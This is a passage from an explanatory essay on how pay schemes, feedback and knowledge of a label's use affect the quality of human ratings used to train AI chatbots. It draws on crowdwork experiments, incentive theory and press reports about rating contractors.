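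In their model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer can measure some tasks only imprecisely and others perhaps not at all. It pays a fixed sum plus a rate for whatever it can measure. Extra effort gets harder as the worker's total effort rises, so working more on one task makes it harder to work more on the others. When the employer raises the rate for one task, the worker shifts attention to it from the rest. So the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the less the employer should pay for results in the parts that compete with it for the worker's effort. Sometimes the best rate is zero, and the employer should pay only a fixed wage.

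Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. Some teachers might also cheat. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

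The case for a fixed wage assumes that people will still do a reasonable amount of work when extra work earns them nothing. This is more plausible in an office than at home. Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted that people working from home would depend more on performance pay, because an employer has less control over what else they do with their time. Many raters work from home, so the theory gives vendors a reason to pay per item as well as a reason not to.

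The model also gives a reason to divide jobs by how easy the work is to measure. A vendor could pay some raters per item for checks with a definite answer, such as whether a cited article exists, and pay others a fixed wage to judge tone or usefulness. Rating tasks often combine both kinds of work. Under the guide for Project Lily, for example, the same contractor judges whether an answer is accurate and whether it is warm enough.

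### What two extra minutes cost

Paying per item could discourage careful work. Suppose a rater earns $0.50 for comparing two answers, and chooses correctly 65% of the time when spending two minutes on each comparison and 80% of the time when spending four. The rater would earn $15 an hour at the faster pace but only $7.50 at the slower, more accurate one.

The rater may still have reasons to be careful. Let m be the value, in dollars, that the rater personally puts on getting a label right. Let c be the share of labels that the vendor checks, and L the rater's loss when a checked label turns out to be wrong. L could include a lost bonus, a rejected payment or a greater risk of dismissal. Care raises the chance of a correct label by 0.15, so it is worth the rater's while if:

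0.15(m + cL) ≥ 0.50

If the vendor checks 5% of labels and the rater doesn't care about accuracy at all (m = 0), L has to be about $67, which is more than four hours' pay for one wrong label. If the rater values a correct label at $1, L still has to be about $47. Checking 20% of labels instead would lower the $67 to about $17.

Telling raters the purpose of their work can raise m, while reviewers and golden questions raise cL. Not knowing the outcome may also affect m. A rater might value a correct label at $2 if it helped to train a model, but suspect that the developer uses only one label in ten. For this rater, m is 20 cents. Unseen impact could make people less careful in this way, although the formula doesn't show how many raters think like this.

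A higher piece rate does not solve the problem. If each comparison pays $1, a rater who spends the two extra minutes gives up $1, so they need twice as strong a reason to be careful. The higher rate helps only if it makes raters more worried about losing the job, which raises L.

The example also assumes checks are reliable. Suppose reviewers reject half of the wrong labels they see and a tenth of the correct ones. Care then protects the rater much less, so L has to rise from $67 to about $167. A rater like the Outlier worker whose reviewer did not know the subject has even less to gain from care. On the other hand, the example assumes there is always another comparison to do. When tasks run out, the minutes a rater saves by rushing may earn nothing, so the rater loses less pay by being careful.

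The developer loses out too. If raters make their mistakes independently, the developer needs a majority vote of seven quick labels to match the accuracy of one careful label. The seven quick labels cost $3.50, while four minutes of careful work at $15 an hour would cost $1.

### What experiments on pay have found

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) tested whether higher pay improves work on Mechanical Turk. In one experiment, they asked people to put images from a traffic camera into chronological order and varied the pay for each set. People paid more per set sorted more sets but did not sort them more accurately. They also thought the work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than people paid less.

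The multitask argument can explain why accuracy did not rise, since a higher rate per set gives workers no reason to sort each set more carefully. By the same argument, accuracy might have fallen as time became more valuable, but it did not. In the typing experiments by Fest and colleagues and by Kosfeld and colleagues, small payments per item also raised output without a measurable increase in errors. So these experiments do not confirm that piece rates harm quality. The harm could be greater in rating, which leaves more room for carelessness than typing does, but this is an inference from the theory.

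In Mason and Watts's second experiment, people searched for words hidden in puzzles. Some were paid per word and others per completed puzzle. Paying per puzzle got better work for less money, presumably because people had a reason to hunt for the last few words. This may be hard to copy in rating. Anyone who knows the solution can see whether a puzzle is complete, but raters paid per batch of fifty comparisons might click through them carelessly, and the vendor couldn't easily tell.

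Some experiments have rewarded accuracy more directly. Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared a range of incentives for Mechanical Turk workers, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). Workers in the control group gave 2.08 correct answers on average. Two schemes each raised this average by almost half an answer. The first penalised workers who disagreed with the others. The second, Bayesian Truth Serum, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will say, and favours answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect.

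That last result suggests that appeals to purpose alone may not improve ratings, though it doesn't rule out a small effect. The better schemes also have a weakness, since a penalty for disagreement could punish a rater who spots a subtle mistake that everyone else missed.

Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, ran randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk with bonuses for good work. The bonuses improved quality on tasks where people could do better by trying harder, and made no difference on others. Trying harder probably helps with a comparison that requires looking things up, and helps less with a choice between two equally good jokes. Ho and colleagues also found signs that workers on a fixed payment expect the requester to reject very poor work. If so, workers rarely think cL is zero, and a vendor benefits from some fear of checks even if it never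 mentions them.

### Paying by the hour

Piece rates can work very well when mistakes come to light. Ho and colleagues cite economist Edward Lazear's study of Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. When Safelite moved its fitters from hourly pay to piece rates, output per worker rose by 44%, and about half of the gain came from the same people working faster. Bad preference labels don't prompt customer complaints, but badly fitted windscreens do, because they leak or break. Safelite could then find out who had fitted the windscreen and make them redo the job unpaid.

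Raters give up much less money by being careful when they are paid by the hour. At $15 an hour, the rater in the invented example earns the same per hour whether a comparison takes two minutes or four, so even a small wish to get it right could be enough to make them take the extra time. But the rater also earns the same per hour if they take ten minutes, or read for four minutes and watch television for six, and a vendor that can't see how carefully raters work can't tell which of these happened.

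Vendors therefore set time targets, which can bring back the problem that hourly pay was supposed to solve. The raters whom GlobalLogic supplied to Google earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, but they still had to hurry. According to the Guardian report that Casilli reposted, the time allowed for a task fell from 30 minutes to 15. Rachael Sawyer, one of the raters, said that the pressure to complete dozens of tasks a day, in about ten minutes each, had led to anxiety and panic attacks.

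Another of these raters worked on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer while under pressure to go faster. She pictured someone who had just learned of the diagnosis, sitting in a car and searching for the text she was editing. She clearly understood why accuracy mattered, so explaining the purpose of the work would have done little for her, though a longer time limit might have helped a lot.

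A Google spokesperson responded that these ratings help the company measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". A measurement can still matter a great deal, for example if the company uses it to decide whether a new version is good enough to release. But a rater who read only this statement might well conclude that careful work changes nothing.

Complaints about time limits go back at least to 2023, when Google was developing Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Contractors earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, and internal documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the vendor Appen and wrote to Congress about the conditions, said an automated system flagged workers for taking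 their time. TechHQ's *Questionable ethics behind the training of the Google Bard AI?* adds that these workers could communicate with Google only through a comment box on each task. An automatic flag for slowness applies L to careful work, so in this case checking would have pushed raters to be less careful.

Even a generous rate may leave important work unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that Outlier workers in five countries said they were not paid for most of the time they spent in training and meetings. A language worker in Portugal estimated that, counting those hours, the true rate was about $4 an hour. Workers paid this way earn nothing for rereading the guidelines, though doing so might improve every rating that follows.

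Experts earn much more. OpenAI's Project Stagecraft pays freelancers at least $50 an hour to write tasks based on their own occupations, according to a Business Insider article quoted in beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*. The project has employed 3,000 to 4,000 people through Handshake AI, a recruitment platform that now also supplies training data. High hourly pay raises L, because well-paid people have more to lose from dismissal, and it doesn't reward speed. This should encourage care, as long as somebody can recognise careless work.

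### Rushing, copying and asking a chatbot

The quickest way to do a rating task is to click an answer without reading the material. When the task also requires an explanation, raters can reuse an old one or have a chatbot write it. A chatbot takes only seconds to write the summary and critiques that a Project Lily task requires.

On that project, this shortcut could do harm beyond a bad rating. Cox reported that contractors must escalate conversations that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. A contractor who pastes a conversation into a chatbot without reading it will miss these problems, and may also share a stranger's private messages with another company.

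Cox's later article covers contractors on various OpenAI projects, so it does not show how common AI use is on Project Lily. One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time", and that it is pretty much the only thing that gets them removed immediately. In Slack channels where contractors ask each other for advice, many post a piece of work and ask whether AI wrote it, and the contractor said the answer was usually yes. Reviewers have to rely on their own judgement, because their instructions forbid automatic AI detectors as unreliable.

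The invented example helps explain why vendors treat AI use so severely. Suppose a rater can paste in a chatbot's choice in one minute, earning $30 an hour, and the chatbot is right 75% of the time. Judging the comparison carefully would take four minutes and raise accuracy by only five percentage points. In the extra three minutes, the rater could paste in three more choices and earn another $1.50. If the vendor checks 5% of labels and the rater doesn't care about accuracy, the penalty for a wrong label would have to reach $600 to make careful work worthwhile. Vendors couldn't impose such a penalty for an ordinary mistake, so they have to punish the use of AI itself.

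A developer has reason to object when raters secretly use a chatbot, even if the chatbot is right more often than a hurried human. The developer already uses AI feedback where that is good enough, and it hires people to get judgements that differ from a model's. When raters submit a chatbot's answers as their own, the developer is paying for labels it could have produced itself for a fraction of the price. It also can't tell which labels came from a chatbot.

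Scale AI's work for Google is an older example of large-scale shortcuts. Internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. and summarised by Futurism describe a project called Bulba Experts, which was supposed to employ experts in relevant fields to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models. A former contributor said the project had no authentication at first, according to ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. Even if that is right, a plausible critique by someone who never read the answer is much harder to filter out than gibberish.

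### How many crowdworkers use AI?

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for AI use among 250 Americans on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a similar marketplace aimed at researchers. In July and August 2025, they posted a survey about drones and privacy and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or admitted to using AI.

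On the basic five-minute survey, they suspected 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Everyone earned $1.25 and had an approval rate above 98% on past work. The payment was the same however long the survey took, so it was effectively a piece rate. It gave people on both marketplaces the same reason to hurry, so it can't explain the tenfold difference. Who uses a marketplace and what they have learned to expect there must matter a great deal. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together, or one person may have filled in several surveys.

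Another of Xu and Malkin's findings suggests that people who use AI aren't only trying to finish faster. The people they suspected of using it took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. They may have been trying to avoid mental effort, or doing several jobs at once. They were also less attentive, with 67% passing a simple comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. A chatbot would have had no trouble with that question, so Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used AI for the writing and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly.

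When Xu and Malkin asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no AI use. The starting rate was only 8% of fifty people, so this is weak evidence that a request is enough. Doubling both the survey's length and the pay did not increase AI use. On Mechanical Turk, they also disabled copy and paste. Suspected AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but some people seem to have switched to another shortcut, since 29.4% then gave useless answers, such as replying "yes" to an open question.

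The survey had no confirmed cases of AI use to test these methods against, so the percentages are estimates. They are even harder to apply to raters, because Xu and Malkin's main signal was pasted text, and a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better only has to click A or B. Developers' projects also screen people and review their work more than a five-minute survey does. The 83.7% is a reason for caution about buying human judgement on Mechanical Turk, not an estimate of the share of preference labels that AI produces.

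Researchers who buy crowdwork report the same problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, who may have been better at noticing or may have run more studies. Of the 44, 28 regarded unusually fast work as a sign of AI use, but checking for speed would miss AI users who worked as slowly as the people in Xu and Malkin's survey. Six had kept the AI-generated answers in their data without any special treatment.

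Nine of the 155 researchers who took Velutharambath and colleagues' survey admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of it, even though they worry about this problem professionally.

### Money or indifference

These accounts show that shortcuts are common in some places, but not that pay per item causes them. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company requires its contractors to install time-tracking software. Mercor has still caught some of them using AI to rate AI outputs. Companies mostly track time when they pay by the hour, so people probably take this shortcut on hourly pay too, where it makes their day easier but doesn't raise their income.

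The contractor who lost a job on an OpenAI project for using AI told Cox they had needed "a little boost" and had felt neither joy in the work nor any sense of contributing to society. They did not blame money. That sounds like a low m, and perhaps hearing what the work had achieved would have raised it. But the contractor gave this explanation after being dismissed, and boredom alone might have been enough to lead them to use AI. Thousands of other contractors had presumably heard just as little about their impact and did not get caught, either because they worked honestly or because they hid their AI use better.

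The contractor who told Cox about choosing answers at random, or picking the worst, doubted that this did much damage, because hundreds of other people were rating too. Someone who thinks one label among so many makes little difference has little reason to spend two more minutes on it, or to feel guilty for not doing so. Accurate outcome feedback might correct that belief if the label does matter, but would confirm it if the label doesn't.

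This contractor also wanted to sabotage the models. For such a person, m is negative because a correct label works against what they want, and proof that individual ratings change a model would encourage them to do more harm.

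## What raters cannot learn without seeing outcomes

A well-paid rater who wants to get every label right can still make the same mistake for months if nobody points it out. More motivation, whether from better pay or an explanation of the work's purpose, won't help because the rater doesn't know what to do differently. A lack of feedback could therefore lower quality even when raters try hard.

### When experience produces skill

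In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why experienced people's intuitions are sometimes excellent and sometimes poor. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often saw the right move at once, and Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, including those of professional statisticians. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. First, the environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, which are signs that reliably predict what happens next. Second, people must be able to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

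Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Such infections have early signs, and nurses soon find out whether the baby was ill. Experts who forecast political events many years ahead also get plenty of practice, but such events are too irregular to predict. These experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

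People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Rating a long AI answer takes several kinds of judgement, and only some meet both conditions. A programmer can run a model's code and see whether it works, without any help from the vendor. An answer about chemotherapy may contain errors that a specialist would recognise, but a rater who misses them never finds out, and so gets no feedback from which to learn the cues. Judging whether career advice will serve someone well in ten years is closer to political forecasting, and even good feedback might not help much. Red-teamers have an advantage over raters because they usually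 see at once whether an attack has worked, but they can't see whether the developer considers the failure serious.

People can therefore be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another. Kahneman and Klein mentioned auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, a lawyer who rates legal answers may have learned from years in court which arguments hold up but had little practice at spotting a fluent argument that relies on an invented case.

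Raters can't rely on feeling sure, either. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on whether the information fits together rather than on how good it is. Chatbots' answers usually fit together well even when they are wrong, so raters may feel surer of them than they should. People also tend to replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing, so a rater who can't tell which answer is correct might choose the one that sounds more knowledgeable.

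Developers keep retraining their models, so a cue that helped raters spot one version's mistakes may be useless with the next. Raters would then need new feedback to learn new cues.

### Learning to predict the reviewer

Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues noted in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (2012) that most marketplaces for small online tasks told workers only whether the client had accepted or rejected their work, often days later. Suppose a reviewer likewise rejects some of a preference rater's labels without giving a reason. The rater looks for a pattern in recent verdicts and easily sees that the reviewer tends to accept a label when the chosen answer is long and has headings. It is much harder to see whether the reviewer favours accurate answers, because checking accuracy takes research, which the reviewer may not have done either. The rater starts choosing long answers with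 headings, gets fewer rejections, and concludes that they are getting better at the job.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Imagine a reviewer who always prefers the longer answer, which is the better one in 60% of comparisons. A new rater judges the answers on their merits and is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is longer. The rater then agrees with the reviewer in only 54% of comparisons:

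0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

Once the rater learns to always choose the longer answer, agreement rises to 100% but accuracy falls to 60%. A vendor that measures only agreement would wrongly conclude that it had trained the rater well.

Real reviewers are rarely this bad, and raters can learn well by predicting a good one. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes at random, raters can't predict the mistakes, so they can raise their agreement with the reviewer only by judging better. Mistakes that follow a pattern are harmful because raters can learn to predict and copy them. If the vendor promotes the raters with the highest agreement to reviewers, they may pass the pattern on to the next group.

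A vendor can test what raters are learning by using golden questions whose answers someone has verified independently, for instance by running the code or looking up the sources. It can then track each rater's accuracy on these questions and agreement with reviewers. If both rise, the rater is learning to judge answers, but if only agreement rises, the rater is probably learning to predict the reviewer. The clearest evidence that raters are learning to predict reviewers would be experienced raters doing worse than newcomers on comparisons that reviewers usually get wrong.

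The test has to follow the same raters over time, because a vendor that dismisses raters with low agreement will see average agreement rise even if nobody learns anything. The vendor also can't use the reviewers' majority verdict as the verified answer, since that would contain the same errors. The whole pattern is a prediction from how people learn, and the experiments below test only parts of it.

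### What feedback did for crowdworkers

Dow and colleagues tested whether fuller feedback improves work on Mechanical Turk. They recruited 207 people to review six products they owned, for $1.50 in total regardless of quality. One group went straight from one review to the next. A second group assessed each of their own reviews using a checklist of what a good review contains. A third group received a rating and comments from an expert on the research team, who read each review while its writer worked on the next one.

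The same expert rated everyone's reviews from 1 to 9 without knowing which group each writer was in. The average was 5.69 without feedback, 6.01 with the expert's feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. Both gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the expert's feedback and self-assessment could be. People who assessed themselves also improved by about a quarter of a point with each review, while those without feedback did not improve.

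Some of the apparent improvement may reflect who dropped out. Of the people without feedback, 47% left before finishing, compared with 61% of those who heard from the expert and 78% of those who assessed themselves. Dow and colleagues acknowledged that weak writers may have left when they realised that the job involved assessment, which would raise the average even if nobody learned anything. After further exclusions, they analysed 105 people, only 20 of whom had assessed themselves.

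The expert who gave the feedback also graded the results, so people may just have learned what this expert liked. Dow and colleagues asked several hundred other crowdworkers to rate the reviews with the same checklist and found no significant difference between the groups, which is roughly what one would expect if the writers had learned to please the expert. But the crowdworkers' ratings were too erratic to be a good test, and the writers who assessed themselves scored highest without ever seeing the expert's verdicts. A freelance editor who had given no feedback also rated the revised reviews slightly higher than the originals (5.87 against 5.58).

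A checklist worked about as well as an expert, which is encouraging because a vendor can give raters a checklist without knowing any outcomes. The checklist might ask whether they read both answers to the end and looked up the main claims. However, it would cover only the mistakes its author thought of. The people who assessed themselves may have improved their work, but they still overestimated it, rating their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did.

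The task in Hijikata and Ishizaki (2025), *Influence of deliverable evaluation feedback and additional reward on worker's motivation*, was closer to rating. Workers on CrowdWorks, a Japanese marketplace, looked at 20 photographs and decided which of two similar flowers each one showed. They could then stop or do another 20. After the first round, 259 workers saw the percentage they had got right, and 271 saw no score.

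In the second round, workers who had seen their score were right 83% of the time, compared with 82% for the others. Average accuracy in both groups was eight points higher than in the first round, so workers seem to have learned from practice or from the instructions that stayed on the screen, and seeing the score made no measurable difference. The score showed workers how many flowers they had got wrong but not which ones, so they couldn't learn from it what had misled them. Raters who are told only that they missed a 97% accuracy target can't learn this either.

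Seeing their score may have motivated some workers to continue. Among workers who got at least 80% right in the first round, 85% of those who saw their score continued, compared with 80% of those who did not. Hijikata and Ishizaki concluded that feedback helps keep good workers going. But their statistical test also included a third group, which could earn a bonus and was much less likely to continue. The five-point gap between the other two groups could easily be chance.

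### Training a program and watching it learn

None of these workers saw their work change anything, but volunteers did in a series of experiments with TAMER, a method for teaching a program to play a game. A person watches the program play and presses one key to approve of a move and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict this feedback and makes the move with the highest predicted approval. The person can see its play change during the game. A reward model also learns to predict human approval, but raters don't watch it learn.

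*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people teach differently when they know their feedback has an effect. Students at the University of Texas judged a program's moves in Tetris. Of these students, 27 knew the program was learning from them, and 30 believed they were criticising a recording. In fact, the program learned from both groups. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their programs ended up playing about equally well. On both measures, the statistical analysis favoured no difference over a difference by more than four to one.

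This is probably the closest anyone has come to a randomised test of whether people judge better when they believe their judgements matter, and it found no benefit. But students were told to press a key whenever the program made a good or bad move, so both groups gave feedback often and there was little room for a difference. Both groups also saw the program change, whatever they thought caused it. The experiment therefore tested only the effect of believing that one's feedback matters, and raters who see no change at all might behave differently.

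*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) tested what happens when trainers get more information about the program they are training. The study analysed 51 people who trained a Tetris program over the internet for up to a week. Sixteen saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a chart of how many lines the program had cleared in each game (clearing lines is the aim of Tetris). The remaining 19 saw a chart of how uncertain the program was about its moves.

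| Trainers saw | Amount of feedback, compared with game only | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | 1.0 | 927 |
| Game and performance chart | 1.7 times | 1,242 |
| Game and uncertainty chart | 3.9 times | 645 |

The trainers who gave by far the most feedback produced the worst programs. Both charts clearly increased the amount of feedback, but the differences in how many lines the programs cleared could be due to chance. Li and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their abstract that the performance chart had improved the programs, which overstates their results.

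Li and colleagues suspected that trainers who saw the uncertainty bar were pressing keys just to lower it. The bar was high when a position looked unlike any that the trainer had already judged, and any key press lowered it, whether the judgement was right or wrong. To see whether this could explain the results, they took the records of trainers who had seen only the game and added random feedback to a quarter of the moves that these trainers had left unjudged. The resulting programs played about as badly as those of the uncertainty group, which fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it. A vendor that shows raters a running total of finished labels may encourage careless labelling in the same way, since a careless label raises the total as much as a careful one.

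Knox and colleagues also tried, without success, to improve the teaching by drawing out more feedback. In a second experiment, 79 students trained programs, some of which made worse moves whenever the student's feedback became less frequent. The most successful trainers seemed to respond with more feedback, although the evidence was weak. Overall, the programs that varied their moves this way learned to play worse than those that always made the move with the highest predicted approval.

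Competition has had better results. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017), a study of 85 people, found that a leaderboard of everyone's programs led to more training and better play. It also reported that messages telling some trainers how their program compared with others improved the programs further. However, *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014), an earlier report on the same number of people, found that the messages increased training time without improving the programs.

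In a much larger TAMER study, *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (2015), Li, Hung and Whiteson had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum train a program to play a version of Super Mario. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), competition significantly improved the programs' performance in the Mario game and helped the best trainers most. But the analysis grouped trainers by how well their programs ended up playing, so it is hard to tell whether competition helped people who were already good trainers or made more people good trainers.

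Each trainer in these experiments taught their own program and could watch it play. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which numbers to show people than about what raters lose when they see no results. They suggest that a vendor should show raters a measure that improves only when their work is good. Such a measure is much harder to find for preference labels than for Tetris, which has a score.

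### One label among fifty thousand

A developer would find it almost impossible to tell a rater what a particular label had changed, even if it wanted to. Suppose 50,000 labels raise a chatbot's score from 65% to 70% on a test of 1,000 questions. If every label contributed equally, each would add a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, but the margin of error on the final score is nearly three points either way. A rater who worked full-time for two months on 5,000 of the labels would account for half a point, which is still too little to detect.

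Labels don't contribute equally. The thousandth label against flattery probably adds less than the first. Engineers could in principle train the model with and without a given label and compare the results, but random choices in training, such as the order of the data, would probably change the model far more than one label does.

Knowing how a label affected the chatbot wouldn't tell the rater whether the label was right. A careful label that favours a cautious medical answer might lower the chatbot's score on a test of how much users enjoy talking to it. To learn, a rater needs to know which answer was better and why.

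Vendors can therefore help raters most by showing them a later verdict from an expert who had time to check the answers. The verdict should come with a reason and with the original comparison, which the rater will probably have forgotten. Such verdicts take a lot of expert time. The expert in the experiment by Dow and colleagues spent about 60 hours assessing product reviews, which are much easier to check than tax advice. If experts check 5% of labels, a rater who does 100 comparisons a week and gets 30% of them wrong will hear about only one or two mistakes a week. Experts could find more mistakes by choosing comparisons on which raters disagreed, but they would then miss the mistakes that all raters make.

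Reporting results for a whole batch takes less work per rater than tracing individual labels. If a developer reported that the model invented fewer sources after training on the batch, raters would learn that their work had an effect, but not how to judge better. They would learn more from a breakdown of their mistakes. If experts found that raters had preferred an answer with an invented source in 40 out of 200 comparisons, everyone on the project would know what to look for.

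Raters could also learn from their own inconsistencies, which a vendor can find without an expert. Kahneman and Klein described a study of 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality tests. The researcher built a formula from each clinician's past diagnoses, and it almost always did better on new patients than that clinician did, probably because people judge similar cases differently from one occasion to the next and a formula doesn't. A vendor could repeat a comparison after a month and show the rater both choices if they differ. This would reveal inconsistent judgement, but not mistakes the rater makes every time.

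Kahneman's army experience is a reason not to expect too much from batch results alone. He saw figures showing how badly the assessments predicted success, but he remained just as confident in the next assessment. Raters who learn that their project got 20% of comparisons wrong may likewise assume that other people made the mistakes. They would probably find it harder to dismiss an expert's note on what they missed in a comparison they remember making.

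## How knowing the use changes the judgement itself

An expert's correction helps a rater only if both are answering the same question. A rater comparing two chatbot answers might choose the one they like, the one the developer would want or the one the public ought to get, and these may differ. What raters know or guess about how a label will be used affects which one they choose, so information about the use can change labels even when raters don't try any harder.

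### Dividing ten dollars

The most direct evidence comes from the ultimatum game, a standard way of studying fairness. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Responders who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

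The game suits this question because it has no correct answers. Someone who starts to reject $2 offers has not become more accurate, so extra care alone can't explain the change in behaviour.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recruited people on Prolific to play 24 rounds as the responder. In each round, an AI or another participant proposed a split of $10 that gave the responder $1 to $6. The researchers counted offers of up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 people that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session, and showed them a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. The 103 people in the control group heard nothing about training.

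People who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than people who did not, but the two groups treated fair offers alike. Treiman and colleagues showed the rejection rates only in charts, but their test results imply a gap of a little over a third of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the variation among participants.

These people could have been acting in their own interest, since they expected to meet the AI again for higher stakes. A second experiment therefore added a group of 107 people who trained an AI that only others would meet. Another 127 trained an AI they would meet themselves, and 101 were in the control group. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, this time by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ measurably from each other. Unlike in the first experiment, both training groups also rejected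 more of the fair offers, mainly those of $4.

WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior* describes a further version in which nobody in the study would ever meet the trained AI. The results were again similar. If people were rejecting low offers to protect future players, the effect should have shrunk in this version, which had none to protect.

Some of the difference could come from feeling watched, because the control group never saw the webcam picture. Treiman and colleagues also did not tell participants how the AI would learn from them, so people may have imagined quite different things.

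Rejecting offers also cost participants little. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so if each amount came up equally often, somebody who rejected every unfair offer gave up about five cents on average. The low cost makes the experiment weak evidence that people will make sacrifices to improve an AI, but no less relevant to raters. Raters usually earn the same whichever response they choose, so even a slight wish to influence the model could change a label.

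### A change that outlasted the training

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, PNAS, 2024) reported five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again changed their choices to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers later invited participants to play again and told them their responses would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before kept behaving as they had during training, which the researchers took as a sign that the behaviour had become a habit.

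A similar habit could cause trouble when a vendor moves raters between projects. A rater who has spent a month deciding how a chatbot ought to behave may keep judging that way on a project where raters are meant to consider only what users enjoy. A new instruction might not undo the habit. But rejecting unfair offers is a simple rule to repeat, and habits from a more varied task may fade faster.

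The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool told WashU that people may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested this idea in three more experiments. Participants now trained an AI responder, and some would later make proposals to it themselves. To earn the most, participants should have accepted low offers, because this paid more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. They rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues concluded that people who train an AI tend to rely on intuition instead of working out what the training will do. Telling raters how their labels will be used may therefore change their answers without making them think carefully about the consequences.

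### When the effect on strangers made no difference

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) got a different result in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*. They used dictator games, in which one player chooses between two ways of dividing money and the other has no say. In 2020, 161 students in Frankfurt made 30 such choices each. An algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st on each student's behalf, for real money.

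Some students also learned that their choices would help train an algorithm that would divide money between two future participants. They behaved no less selfishly than students whose choices affected only their own pair. Linking the students' pay to what the algorithm gave their future counterparts made no difference either. Students became more generous only when they also had a 50% chance of receiving the other player's share of this later payment. This increase in generosity was larger than self-interest could explain.

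This conflicts less with the ultimatum experiments than it seems to, because all the students knew they were training an algorithm. Klockmann and colleagues tested the added effect of learning that strangers would be affected too. Each group also had only 30 to 34 students making choices, enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points but not a much smaller one. Still, the result suggests that telling people a model will serve the public may not be enough to make them consider the public.

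How much people's choices count may also affect what they choose. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions influenced an algorithm. When people had less influence, they chose more selfishly, although their incentives had not changed. The researchers attributed this to a weaker sense of responsibility. A rater who learns that a label is one of 50,000 might therefore choose a different answer, as well as take less care. Raters have no money to keep, however, so it is hard to say what a selfish choice would be for them, though it might be the answer they find more entertaining.

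### Seeing a feature and finding a violation

People's answers can change even if nobody mentions training. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in the school meal policy.

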